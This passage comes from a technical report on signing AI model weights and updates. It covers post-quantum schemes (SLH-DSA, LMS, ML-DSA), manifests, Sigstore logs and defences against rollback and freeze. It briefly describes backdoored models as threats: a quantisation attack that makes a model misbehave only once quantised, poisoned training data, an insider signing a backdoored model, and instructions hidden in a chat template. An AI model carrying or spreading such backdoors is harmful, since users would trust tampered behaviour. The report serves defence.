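Signing takes about a thousand times as much work as verifying. The signer has to rebuild seven trees, each with 512 one-time keys. Each key takes 561 hashes, including 525 to run 35 chains from start to end. With the FORS trees, the total is 2.19 million hashes, which take about 0.2 seconds on the 3.1 GHz processor that Dang cites.

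The SPHINCS+ public key takes 32 bytes, compared with 1,312 for ML-DSA-44. But a publisher sends a signature with every update, and an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, less than a third the size of a SPHINCS+ signature.

### Small and fast variants

NIST approved six sizes, each of which can use either the SHA-2 or the SHAKE family of hash functions. In their names, the number is the length of each value in bits, "s" means small signatures, and "f" means fast signing.

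| Variant | Security category | Layers × tree height | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA-128s | 1 | 7 × 9 | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 1 | 22 × 3 | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 3 | 7 × 9 | 48 bytes | 16,224 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-192f | 3 | 22 × 3 | 48 bytes | 35,664 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 5 | 8 × 8 | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 5 | 17 × 4 | 64 bytes | 49,856 bytes |

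The fast variants have more layers of smaller trees. In SLH-DSA-128f, the signer rebuilds 22 trees of eight keys each, or 176 keys instead of 3,584, which cuts signing to about 105,000 hashes. But the signature then contains 22 Winternitz signatures instead of seven, and checking them all raises verification to around 6,500 hashes. The small variants suit model updates better because a publisher signs each update once, while thousands of devices may check it.

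### What an attacker would have to break

A forger without the private key has few options. The forger could try to run a Winternitz chain backwards or find a FORS value that the signer has not revealed, both of which require finding an input for a given hash. The forger could also try to replace part of a tree with different data with the same hash, search for a message whose digest selects only revealed FORS values, or work out the secret seed. A good hash function makes all of these attacks infeasible.

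None of these attacks uses the polynomial structure that Anthropic's lattice algorithm exploits, or the repeating patterns that Shor's algorithm needs. Grover's search does apply, and would find an input for a 16-byte hash in about 2⁶⁴ steps. The quantum computer must perform these steps one after another, which would take about 585,000 years at a million hashes per second. SLH-DSA also adds the key's public seed and the value's position to the input of each hash. This makes it harder for attackers to save time by testing each guess against millions of published hashes at once, because a guess for one position is useless at another.

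SLH-DSA does not require its hash function to be collision-resistant. NIST says that an attacker who could find two inputs with the same hash is not believed to gain any advantage against the scheme itself. However, the files behind a manifest still depend on collision resistance. An attacker who can find collisions and submit files to the signer could swap a harmless file for a harmful one with the same SHA-256 digest, and choosing SLH-DSA-256s would not make this harder.

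The verifier has to trust a hash function whether the publisher signs with RSA, ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, because the manifest's digests rely on one. ML-DSA adds an assumption about lattices, whereas SLH-DSA's security depends only on the hash function. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) calls this the scheme's main advantage over lattice signatures.

SLH-DSA relies on each upper key always signing the same root, but a hardware fault can break this assumption. If an attacker disturbs the signing device, for example with a voltage spike, the device may calculate a wrong root and sign it. That one-time key has then signed two different values, which can be enough for a forgery.

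### LMS and XMSS

LMS (Leighton-Micali signatures) and XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) also combine Winternitz chains with Merkle trees, but their one-time keys sign messages directly, without FORS. The signer uses the keys in order and keeps a counter to track the next unused one. Cryptographers call this counter the state, and call SLH-DSA stateless because it doesn't need one.

Keeping a counter makes the signatures much smaller. For example, in an LMS tree with 1,024 one-time keys, 24-byte values and hexadecimal digits, each signature contains one value from each of 51 chains and a path of ten hashes, for a total of 1,464 bytes. A random value and a few labels bring the signature to 1,500 bytes, about a fifth of the size of an SLH-DSA-128s signature. Checking it takes roughly 420 hashes, compared with 2,214 for SLH-DSA-128s.

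Using the same key twice can let an attacker forge signatures. In the example with one digit, suppose the signer signs 5 and later signs 9 with the same two chains. The first signature reveals x₅ and y₁₀, and the second reveals x₉ and y₆. An attacker now has x₅ and y₆, the earliest known value on each chain, and can sign 7 by applying F twice to each to get x₇ and y₈. The checksum for 7 is 8, so the signature is valid. The attacker can sign 6 and 8 in the same way. Real keys have more chains, so the attacker must search for a message whose digits and checksum can all be reached from the revealed values, but NIST warns that forgeries become feasible once a Winternitz key is used to sign twice.

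A restored backup can cause a one-time key to be reused without any attack. Suppose a publisher keeps an LMS key in a file and backs it up when the counter stands at 40. It signs three releases with keys 40, 41 and 42 before the disk fails. The restored file lists key 40 as unused, so the publisher signs the next release with it. Two releases now carry valid signatures from key 40, and anyone who downloads both can start looking for a forgery. Copying a virtual machine, or using the same key on two servers to share the load, leads to the same result.

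To try to prevent such copies, NIST's SP 800-208 (NIST, 2020) requires LMS and XMSS signers to generate keys and signatures inside hardware modules that do not let secret keys leave. According to wolfSSL's *Special Rules for LMS and XMSS*, the module must also meet at least the third of four levels in the US standard for cryptographic hardware, which includes protection against physical tampering. With no copy of the key outside the device, no one can restore an old counter. The device should also record each one-time key as used before it releases the signature, because a power cut between releasing the signature and recording the key could otherwise make it use the key again.

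However, the publisher loses the key if the device breaks. To prepare for this, it can set up a second device with a separate key and ship products that accept both keys from the start. Alternatively, it can use a top tree on one device to sign the roots of separate trees on several others, so products need to store only one root.

### Can a model publisher manage the state?

A publisher who signs twelve releases a year can use a tree with 1,024 keys for 85 years before running out. With so few signatures, two employees also have time to write down the key number for each release and compare it with the last entry.

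At 50 signatures a day, an automated pipeline that also signs adapters, configuration files and test builds would exhaust the same tree in about three weeks. A larger tree would last longer, but there would still be nobody checking the counter by hand.

Signing only rarely carries its own risk, because the employee who set up the device may have left by the time it fails. The successor may then restore its key as if it were any other file, which can cause a one-time key to be reused. Verification doesn't reveal the mistake, since a signature made with a reused key verifies normally. Each LMS signature includes the number of its one-time key, so someone watching a transparency log could notice the same number on two different manifests. But an attacker may have seen both by then, and since a forged signature leads to the same root as a genuine one, the publisher would have to replace the root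 key on every device.

A disciplined publisher with suitable hardware can therefore manage the state, but gains little by it. Choosing LMS over SLH-DSA-128s saves about six kilobytes per signature, which is tiny compared with the 131 gigabytes of the Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue. The saving matters more for a small chip that has very little memory and checks its own firmware. Ericsson argues that the counter and the ban on exporting keys create "opportunities for users to shoot themselves in the foot", so it wants NIST to recommend stateless signatures in general.

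NIST's original case for LMS and XMSS has also weakened. NIST (2020) considered them most appropriate for applications that could carefully control the private key and could not wait for its main post-quantum standards. Two of those standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, have been available since August 2024.

### A smaller SLH-DSA

NIST is preparing versions of SLH-DSA that come closer to LMS in size but still need no counter. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, April 2026) proposes six parameter sets for signing software, firmware and certificates. In exchange for the smaller size, each set limits a key to 2²⁴ signatures (about 16.8 million) instead of 2⁶⁴, but hardly any publisher needs that many. The comment period ended on 12 June, and NIST still lists the document as a draft. A footnote in FIPS 205 already describes the new sets as approved,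 but publishers should wait for the final version before relying on them.

The table compares them with the existing small variants, using figures from Dang and from Fluhrer's *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (2026). The "24" in the new names refers to the limit.

| Variant | Signature | Hashes to verify | Hashes to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 2,214 | 2.2 million |
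| SLH-DSA-128-24 | 3,856 bytes | 311 | 1.5 billion |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 16,224 bytes | 3,183 | 3.8 million |
| SLH-DSA-192-24 | 7,752 bytes | 526 | 2.0 billion |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,792 bytes | 4,692 | 3.3 million |
| SLH-DSA-256-24 | 14,944 bytes | 602 | 2.3 billion |

SLH-DSA-128-24 signatures are smaller because one large tree of height 22 replaces the seven layers, so each signature needs only one Winternitz signature. Its FORS keys have six trees of 2²⁴ values instead of 14 trees of 4,096. The signature contains the random value, 6 × 25 values for FORS, 22 for the path and 68 for the Winternitz chains, for a total of 241 values of 16 bytes each, or 3,856 bytes.

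In exchange, the signer has to build the large tree. Fluhrer notes that the signer can reduce the work from 1.46 billion hashes to 307 million by storing 256 values from the middle of the tree, which takes four kilobytes. Dang estimates that a computer that signs in 0.1 seconds with SLH-DSA-128s would take 13.8 seconds to sign this way if the large tree were stored in advance. That delay would hardly matter to a publisher that releases once a month.

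Such a publisher also wouldn't reach the limit of 2²⁴ signatures, which would last 46 years even at 1,000 a day. The limit matters to a company that signs a separate update for each device. A carmaker with a million cars would use up its key after 16 updates, and one computer would need about 160 days to sign a single update for every car. Dang says that versions with a limit of 2³⁰ and faster signing might suit this case, but NIST doesn't plan to standardise them for now.

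Exceeding the limit is also less dangerous than reusing an LMS key. Dang calculates that SLH-DSA-128-24 still offers 112 bits of security after 2²⁷·²⁵ signatures, nearly ten times the permitted number. The publisher therefore needs only a rough count, and restoring a backup does no harm as long as the total stays well below the limit. Moody and Dang nonetheless require users to ensure they never exceed it. The publisher should count the signatures from every server that holds a copy of the key, and allow for a faulty pipeline that keeps signing.

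Mattsson (2025), in *SPHINCS+ Smaller Parameter Sets*, argued that an even lower limit of 2¹⁶ or 2¹⁰ signatures would be more than enough for certificates that people sign by hand. By Dang's figures, a limit of 2¹⁶ would reduce the smallest signature to 3,008 bytes. NIST decided against a lower limit because it leaves less room for mistakes. Even for publishers who rarely sign, saving another 848 bytes on a model update would not justify that risk.

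Timing matters more than these size differences. Ericsson warns in its comments that the new parameter sets come too late for some systems that have already switched. A carmaker that has to permanently build its verification code into a chip in 2026 can choose SLH-DSA-128s, which is final, but cannot safely use a draft that NIST may still change.

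## How is a model of many gigabytes signed?

Publishers hash a model's files, list the digests in a manifest and sign the manifest, which is usually only a few kilobytes. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA accept messages of any length, so they could in principle sign a 131-gigabyte model directly. But with a manifest, the verifier can tell which file has changed, and the device that holds the private key never has to process the weights.

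### From files to a manifest

Each entry in the manifest gives a file's path and digest. The verifier checks the signature before it compares any digests.

Suppose a small model has three files. The publisher can also calculate a root digest for the whole model by hashing the three file digests together:

root = SHA-256(digest₁ ‖ digest₂ ‖ digest₃).

The table uses invented digests, shortened to four hexadecimal digits.

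| File | Digest when signed | Digest after one weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| model.safetensors | 91c7 | e04b |
| tokenizer.json | 5d18 | 5d18 |
| Root digest | b6e9 | 27fd |

If an intruder on a mirror changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the digest of the weights file changes, and so does the root. The manifest still lists 91c7, so the verifier rejects the update. The intruder could replace 91c7 with e04b in the manifest, but the signature would no longer match, and making a new one requires the publisher's private key.

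The manifest needs the paths as well as the digests. Without them, an intruder could swap two adapters meant for different customers, and every digest would still be on the list. The verifier should also reject any file that the manifest does not list. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of model_signing, the open-source tool for making and checking OMS signatures, added an option to ignore such files. The option is convenient for users who keep notes in the model's folder, but it is risky because an intruder could add a chat template there, and the software that loads the model might use it.

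The signature does not grow with the model, because the signing algorithm first reduces the manifest to a short hash. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes however many files the manifest lists.

### Parallel and tree hashing

SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, so hashing one large file uses only one processor core. To use several cores, the tool can split the file into shards, hash them at the same time, and list a digest for each.

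Smaller shards make a longer manifest. Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, raised the tool's default from about one megabyte to one gigabyte. This made hashing 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model, and shrank the manifest by 99.9%. For the 131-gigabyte Llama model, the digests alone would take about 4.2 megabytes with the old shard size and 4.2 kilobytes with the new one. Schrock found little gain in speed beyond 50 megabytes, so the main benefit of going from there to a gigabyte is the shorter manifest.

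A publisher could also arrange the shard digests in a Merkle tree and sign only its root. To check one of the Llama model's 132 or so shards, a verifier would then need at most eight other digests instead of the full list. This saves little for the Llama model, whose full list takes only four kilobytes, but it would help a device that loads a model in many small pieces and checks each one separately.

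The hash function BLAKE3, which model_signing has supported since version 1.1.0, builds such a tree internally from 1,024-byte pieces. This lets several cores work on the same file and produce a single digest. NIST has not approved BLAKE3, so a publisher that must follow US federal standards should stay with SHA-256.

A model's root digest depends on the hash function and on whether the publisher hashes whole files or shards, so the manifest has to record both.

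### What an OMS signature contains

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) puts the manifest and its signature into one file, usually called model.sig, which sits beside the model. The file has three nested parts. The innermost is a statement in the in-toto format, an open standard for signed claims about software. A Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) holds the statement and the signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope and what the verifier needs to check it.

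| Part | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Subject | Name and root digest of the model |
| Statement | Predicate type | Label for the OMS format and its version |
| Statement | Serialization | Hashing method and ignored paths |
| Statement | Resources | Path and digest of every file or shard |
| Envelope | Payload | The whole statement, encoded as text |
| Envelope | Payload type | Format of the payload |
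| Envelope | Signatures | The signature, with space for a key identifier |
| Bundle | Media type | Version of the bundle format |
| Bundle | Verification material | Certificates, a key identifier or log records, depending on the signing method |

In the code quoted by hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the tool signs the payload type together with the payload, each preceded by its length. An intruder therefore cannot relabel a signed manifest to make other software read it as a different kind of document.

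Maruseac and colleagues point out that a separate signature file lets publishers sign a model without modifying or repackaging it. A publisher moving to post-quantum signatures can therefore issue a new signature for an old model without sending out the weights again. The publisher should first check the stored files against the old signature, or it might sign a copy that someone has altered.

OMS does not prescribe how publishers manage their keys. They have four main options:

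- **An ordinary key pair.** The bundle contains only an identifier for the public key, so the user has to get the key itself from elsewhere.
- **A certificate.** The bundle contains the signer's certificate, and the user needs the certificate of the authority that issued it. Publishers can also sign their own certificates.
- **A key in a hardware device.** The tool reaches the device through PKCS #11, a standard interface for such hardware.
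- **Sigstore.** The tool creates a new key for each signature and links it to the signer's login.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's catalogue is still the clearest example of routine use. Other companies are still testing the format. IBM calls its signatures on Granite models experimental, and Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 of its Trusted Artifact Signer list AI model signing as a "Technology Preview". *Model Transparency*, from Securesign, the community project behind that product, can also sign models packaged as container images, the format many companies use to deploy software. The Sigstore blog has introduced an add-on that checks signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running containers.

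Sigstore designed the tool so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could verify the signatures on uploaded models, or sign models that arrive without one. Neither appears to have made this routine by late 2026, so users of public registries cannot rely on finding a signature.

### Short-lived keys and the transparency log

With an ordinary key, a publisher has to protect the same secret for years. Sigstore avoids this by using each key only once:

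1. The tool hashes the model and builds the statement.
2. The signer logs in with an account at a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated pipeline proves which workflow it is running instead.
3. The tool generates a new key pair. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. It is valid only long enough to sign one model.
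4. The tool signs the statement and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. The tool saves the certificate and proof of the log entry in the bundle. Nobody needs the private key again.

The tool hashes the model first, so the certificate doesn't have to stay valid while the tool reads 131 gigabytes of weights. A verifier can check the signature years later because a signed timestamp shows that the signer made it before the certificate expired.

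Suppose an employee at a model company wants to give one customer a backdoored model. If the company uses an ordinary key and the employee can copy it, the employee can sign the model at home and the company may never find out. With Sigstore, the customer's verifier requires proof that the signature is in a public log. The employee therefore has to record the signature there under the company's identity, and the company can notice it if it monitors the log.

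The employee could still hide the entry if Rekor showed the customer one version of the log and the company another. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses check that each new version of a log only adds to the previous one. They then countersign the new version's checkpoint, a signed root digest of the whole log.

The log is less useful if the employee puts the backdoor in a scheduled release. The log contains digests rather than weights, so the entry looks like the one the company expected. It also doesn't protect publishers who sign outside Sigstore. For example, users who follow the instructions for NVIDIA's catalogue check NVIDIA's own certificate and don't use a log.

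### How far Sigstore has moved beyond P-256

Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* explains that Sigstore's developers hard-coded P-256 and SHA-256 in most of its code because systems that let users choose algorithms have often been insecure. For example, some programs that check JSON Web Tokens, a common format for login credentials, accepted tokens whose algorithm field was set to "none". Anyone could forge such a token by leaving out the signature.

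The security company Trail of Bits has since worked with Sigstore on a safer way to offer a choice of algorithms. A central registry lists the permitted combinations, such as P-384 with SHA-384, and each operator decides in advance which ones to accept. In a demonstration, the company set up a private log to accept only P-521 and 4,096-bit RSA, and it rejected a P-256 signature. The company also wrote experimental code for ML-DSA and LMS in Go, the language Sigstore's services use.

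Sigstore (2025) added ML-DSA to the bundle format so that developers could experiment, choosing it over SLH-DSA for its smaller signatures. The public services would adopt it only once Go's standard cryptography package had a well-tested version. The registry began with ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. In March 2026, Sigstore developer Hayden-IO proposed adding ML-DSA-44, which cryptographers had said was sufficient for most signing (*Add ML-DSA-44, SHAKE256 algorithm identifiers*). In the same proposal, Hayden-IO told developers not to use the LMS entries because no Sigstore software will support them.

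The OMS tool does not support any of this yet. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, the documentation for its signing functions, lists elliptic-curve keys but no ML-DSA option, and Securesign's version limits hardware keys to P-256, P-384 and P-521. The OMS format could hold an ML-DSA signature, but a publisher would have to write its own signing code and give every customer a matching verifier.

Until the tool supports ML-DSA, a publisher can sign with P-384 instead of P-256 and then sign the finished model.sig file with a separate ML-DSA program. The second signature covers the manifest, and therefore every file. It helps only if the customer's system refuses updates without it, since an attacker who forges the first signature can leave out the second.

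### Why larger signatures burden a log

A user who downloads 131 gigabytes will not notice a few extra kilobytes of signature, but the log has to store every entry, and anyone monitoring it has to download them. A Sigstore entry normally contains a public key and two signatures, one on the certificate and one on the statement. Together these take about 200 bytes with P-256 and 1,312 + 2 × 2,420 = 6,152 bytes with ML-DSA-44.

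Sigstore's developers therefore looked for the places where post-quantum signatures matter most. Hayden-IO, in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, goes through the keys that an attacker could break:

- With the key behind one signature, the attacker can sign another model, but has to record it in the log.
- With a login provider's key, the attacker can impersonate a signer and obtain a real certificate. The resulting signature still has to go into the log.
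- With Fulcio's key, the attacker can forge certificates, and again has to log the signatures.
- With Rekor's key, the attacker can forge the proof that a signature is in the log. If the attacker can also forge the witnesses' signatures, nobody may notice.

Hayden-IO proposed starting with Rekor's checkpoints, signing each one with both ML-DSA-65 and Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. The public log would not accept entries with post-quantum signatures because of their size. After an attack on elliptic curves became known, users could still trust older signatures if a post-quantum checkpoint showed that they were already in the log. Later entries would need post-quantum signatures. After the December 2026 reports about P-256, it is hard to set that cutoff because nobody knows when an attacker could first have exploited the weakness.

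In May 2026, *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, by the Red Hat engineer Conner, demonstrated three ways to add post-quantum protection. The first adds ML-DSA signatures to the log. The second also adds an ML-DSA key and signature to every certificate. The third puts many certificates into a Merkle tree and signs only the root, so up to 295 certificates share one ML-DSA signature. The table gives approximate sizes, using ML-DSA-87 for the first two.

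| | Current Sigstore | ML-DSA on the log | ML-DSA on the log and each certificate | Merkle tree of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 750 bytes | 750 bytes | 7.9 KB | 550 bytes |
| Log entry | 1.7 KB | 6.4 KB | 19.3 KB | 490 bytes per certificate in a full batch |
| Bundle | 6.5 KB | 16.9 KB | 43.6 KB | 15.1 KB |
| Works with existing software | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Merkle tree makes the log entries smaller than they are now, but signers have to wait for each batch, and every program that checks signatures needs an update. The wait matters little to a publisher that releases a model once a month, but devices already in use are harder to update.

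In all three demonstrations, the signature on the model itself still used an elliptic curve. The risk is reduced because each key has a certificate that soon expires. An attacker who works out the key a week later would also have to forge a timestamp from when the certificate was valid. But a machine that meets Google's March estimate could break a 256-bit curve in minutes, possibly before the certificate expires.

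Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* reports that some logs built with Tessera, an open-source program, already publish checkpoints signed with ML-DSA, and that test witnesses countersign them with ML-DSA-44. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a more thorough redesign for Sigstore. A user would need little more than a signed checkpoint to verify a signature, and a new entry format would avoid the storage overhead of ML-DSA keys and signatures. Model publishers cannot use this design yet.

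### Pure and pre-hashed signing

A publisher that adopts ML-DSA must also choose between two modes in FIPS 204. Pure ML-DSA signs the message itself, whereas HashML-DSA signs a digest that the signer computed beforehand. The algorithm adds a 0 to the input in pure mode and a 1 in pre-hashed mode, so a verifier set to one mode rejects signatures made in the other.

Pre-hashing is useful when a message is too large to send to the device that holds the key. A manifest already solves this problem because it contains digests of the large files and is small enough to sign in pure mode. A reviewer of Hayden-IO's registry proposal made this point about in-toto statements. Sigstore plans to support only pure mode.

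The manifest helps even more with SLH-DSA, because in pure mode the signer has to hash the message twice. Without a manifest, the signer would have to read all 131 gigabytes of weights twice.

### Difference files, adapters and quantised copies

Many updates come as a new file that modifies the model instead of replacing its full weights. The signature on the original model does not cover this file, because the file has its own digest. Signing the new file alone isn't enough, because its effect depends on the model it modifies.

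Suppose a difference file adds 0.02 to a weight of 0.50, which should give 0.52. If an intruder has already changed the stored weight to 0.80, the update produces 0.82, even though the signature on the difference file is valid. The signed manifest should therefore contain digests of the base model, the difference file and the finished model. The device checks the first two before it applies the update and the third afterwards. The finished model must have exactly the same bits on every device, but processors may round decimal numbers differently, so it is safer for the file to contain the new bytes than amounts to add.

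Publishers may not need difference files if their only aim is to save bandwidth. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* describes a storage format that identifies duplicate pieces of files, which can reduce the data transferred when a user updates a model. The user still gets the complete new file, so an ordinary manifest is enough.

Software often applies an adapter while loading the model and never saves the combined weights, so there is no finished file to hash. The manifest should then identify both the adapter and the base model. For an adapter trained on the three-file model above, the manifest would include the base's root digest, b6e9, and the method used to calculate it. A verifier that calculates 27fd for the base instead would refuse to load the pair.

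OMS has no standard field yet for a model's origin. Maruseac and colleagues list an annotations section as a future addition, and the Coalition for Secure AI says the tool should later support signed statements about origin. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by the developer ralphbean, shows how publishers could use existing formats to publish separate in-toto statements for the OMS manifest, the way they built the model, and the models and datasets they used. ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* would connect these statements by putting the same root digest in each. The verifier must still check that the base model it has loaded is the one named in the list of models and datasets, since a valid signature on that list does not confirm this.

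A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Almost every byte differs from the original, so comparing their digests cannot show whether the copy is genuine. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record containing the digests of the original, the copy and the program that converted it. The record also gives the rounding errors in each layer, and verifiers should reject copies with unusually large errors.

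Small errors do not prove that a copy is harmless. If the program rounds weights to the nearest tenth, it turns 0.249 into 0.2 and 0.251 into 0.3, with an error of 0.049 in both cases. An attacker who controls the original can therefore shift a quantised weight by a full step with a change of 0.002, and the errors will look normal. Sharif cites an attack of this general kind, with a success rate of 88.7%, in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. Developers can detect tampering during conversion more reliably by repeating the conversion from the signed original and comparing digests, if the program always gives the same output. Neither check helps if the attack is already in the original, so developers also need to test the quantised copy.

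### Proposals to sign a model's whole history

Sharif's record of quantised copies is part of a chain of signed records that also covers the training data, the weights, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data. Sharif's design signs every record with P-256 and leaves ML-DSA to a future version. Anyone may submit a draft like Sharif's to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. This one had no official standing and expired on 2 October 2026.

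The draft's signature on the weights covers only their numerical values. Unlike an OMS signature, it would survive if someone moved the same weights to another file format or cleaned a GGUF file with Düzgün's program. But it does not cover the tokenizer, the configuration or the chat template, where timdedid hid harmful instructions, so a publisher would have to sign those separately.

Signing each answer would also prove less than the draft suggests. Sharif wants to stop providers from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but the provider holds the key that signs the answers. It could run the cheaper model and put the expensive model's digest in the record. The draft allows for hardware evidence of what is running, and detecting a swap would depend mostly on that evidence. Moving to ML-DSA would add at least 2,420 bytes to every answer, which may be longer than the answer itself.

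*AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a "Model Bill of Materials", a record of a model's datasets, base models, software and training environment. Publishers would sign the record with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, alone or alongside a classical signature. Organisations could rate their own progress on a five-level scale. The paper leaves testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet that companies could fill in the records accurately or that the records would stop an attack.

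The paper justifies its urgency with a threat it calls "harvest now, forge later", in which attackers collect signed models today to forge signatures later. But as in the car example, the danger comes from devices that still trust an old key, not from stored signatures.

It also says that hybrid signatures remain compatible with verifiers that understand only classical signatures, and that breaking one algorithm does not defeat them, but the second claim holds only for verifiers that require both signatures to be valid. An old device that ignores the ML-DSA signature will still accept an update if an attacker forges the classical one.

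The paper is most useful for recording a model's inputs and its post-quantum signatures together, but it overstates how new the list of inputs is. It says that SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software inventories, do not capture details such as where datasets came from. Sharif says both formats already document a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic proof of it. If Sharif is right, publishers could get much of the benefit by adding the model's root digest to an existing inventory and signing the inventory with ML-DSA.

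## How does a deployed system decide to accept an update?

A device that accepts every validly signed update may install an old model with a known flaw, or one built for different hardware. The verifier therefore has to check more than the signature. A careful update program works in this order:

1. **Fetch the metadata.** The device downloads a small signed description of the update, with its version number, expiry date, compatible hardware and manifest. It limits the size of the download, so an attacker cannot fill its storage with an endless file.
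2. **Verify the signer.** The device checks the signature against its trust root before it acts on anything in the metadata. This stops forged or altered updates and those signed with an impostor's key.
3. **Check version and expiry.** The version must be newer than the last one accepted, and the expiry date must lie in the future. This stops rollback and freeze attacks.
4. **Check the hardware and base model.** This stops an attacker from sending a genuine update to the wrong device, or applying an adapter to a model it was not made for.
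5. **Hash the files.** The device downloads the files and compares their digests with the manifest, which exposes weights changed on a mirror.
6. **Install to a spare slot.** The device writes the new model beside the running one. If an attacker or a power cut interrupts the installation, the old model still works. For the 131-gigabyte Llama model, this takes another 131 gigabytes of storage.
7. **Verify again at load.** This catches changes made on disk since installation.
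8. **Keep a fallback.** If the new model crashes or fails a test, the device returns to the previous one.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

Suppose the carmaker from the earlier example publishes version 7 of its pedestrian-detection model in March. In June it learns that poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor that makes it ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. It publishes a clean version 8 on 10 June, but the signature on version 7 remains valid.

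In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls a mirror offers version 7 to a car that already has version 8. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides version 8 from a car that still has version 7 by answering every request with the metadata from 9 June.

A version counter stops the rollback. The car stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any update with a lower one. The number must be in the signed metadata, or the attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9. The counter does not stop the freeze, because the car never receives a number lower than the one it has stored.

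Expiring metadata lets a car detect when its update information is out of date. Suppose a carmaker signs new metadata every day and each copy is valid for 24 hours. If an attacker blocks the connection after the car receives the 9 June copy, the car will have no valid metadata once that copy expires on 10 June. It still cannot download a newer model while the connection is blocked, but it can warn the driver or switch off the affected feature.

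Both defences can fail if an attacker controls the car's disk or clock. Restoring an old copy of the disk also restores the old version number, so it is safer to keep the number in a hardware counter that only goes up. If the attacker sets the clock back to 9 June, the old metadata looks current.

Operators often start new data centre servers from a standard disk image, and these servers have no record of earlier versions. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, guarantees only that a client will not install anything older than what it already knew was available, so a new server could accept an outdated update. The operator should therefore include the lowest acceptable version number in the disk image.

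Keeping a fallback also conflicts with blocking rollbacks. If an attacker can make version 8 crash, the car may return to version 7, which has a backdoor. One compromise is to raise the minimum version as soon as the new model has run successfully, then delete the old copy. When the old version has a known backdoor, switching the feature off may be safer than any fallback.

Expiry dates also require the publisher to keep signing new metadata, even when it has nothing to release. If its signing service is down too long, every device stops accepting updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing by far the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat it addresses as narrow. Regular signing still seems worthwhile for a model with a known backdoor, since an attacker benefits from every extra day that devices run it.

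### The Update Framework

Many publishers keep one signing key on the server that builds their releases, and anyone who breaks into that server can sign anything. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* describes how stolen credentials for an automated build system could have let an attacker sign and publish HashiCorp's software. Nobody had found a malicious release when Aikido published its account.

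TUF limits the damage by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets metadata | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Online |

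A client first looks for new root metadata, then checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets metadata and finally the file. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining files that were never released together, such as a new adapter and last year's base model.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it must be online. Nesbitt explains that a thief who has only this key cannot add a file, change a digest or approve another key. Nesbitt also says that a freeze attack ends once the timestamps expire, but a thief with the timestamp key can keep signing new ones. The attack then lasts until the snapshot metadata expires, so that expiry date should not be too distant.

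Each role can require signatures from a minimum number of its keys, called a threshold. If the root role has five keys and a threshold of three, a thief with two of them cannot change anything, and the publisher can lose two and still sign. The client must count each key only once. Sigstore's Go library had a similar counting bug with transparency logs. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57022 · Go · Github.Com/Sigstore/Sigstore-Go* (2026), it counted log entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several.

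To replace root keys, the publisher signs a new list of keys with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A device that has been offline for years downloads each list in turn and checks its signatures against the keys in the previous list.

Replacing keys also repairs the damage from a fast-forward attack, in which someone with stolen keys publishes a very high version number so that every genuine update looks old. When the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata, including the false version number.

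TUF does not inspect the contents of the files it delivers, so it can distribute model weights as easily as programs. It also lets publishers add their own information about each file, such as the digest of the base model that an adapter needs.

TUF's reference software supports only RSA, Ed25519 and P-256, although the specification allows other schemes. *ML-DSA signing scheme for TUF metadata* (Skogman, 2026) proposes adding all three sizes of ML-DSA. The list of files in a large repository may be too big to send to the hardware device that holds the key, so the proposed scheme signs only 68 bytes: the letters "tuf", a version byte and a 64-byte SHA-512 digest of the metadata. The verifier must take the algorithm from metadata it already trusts and must not try another algorithm if the check fails. The proposal was still a draft in spring 2026.

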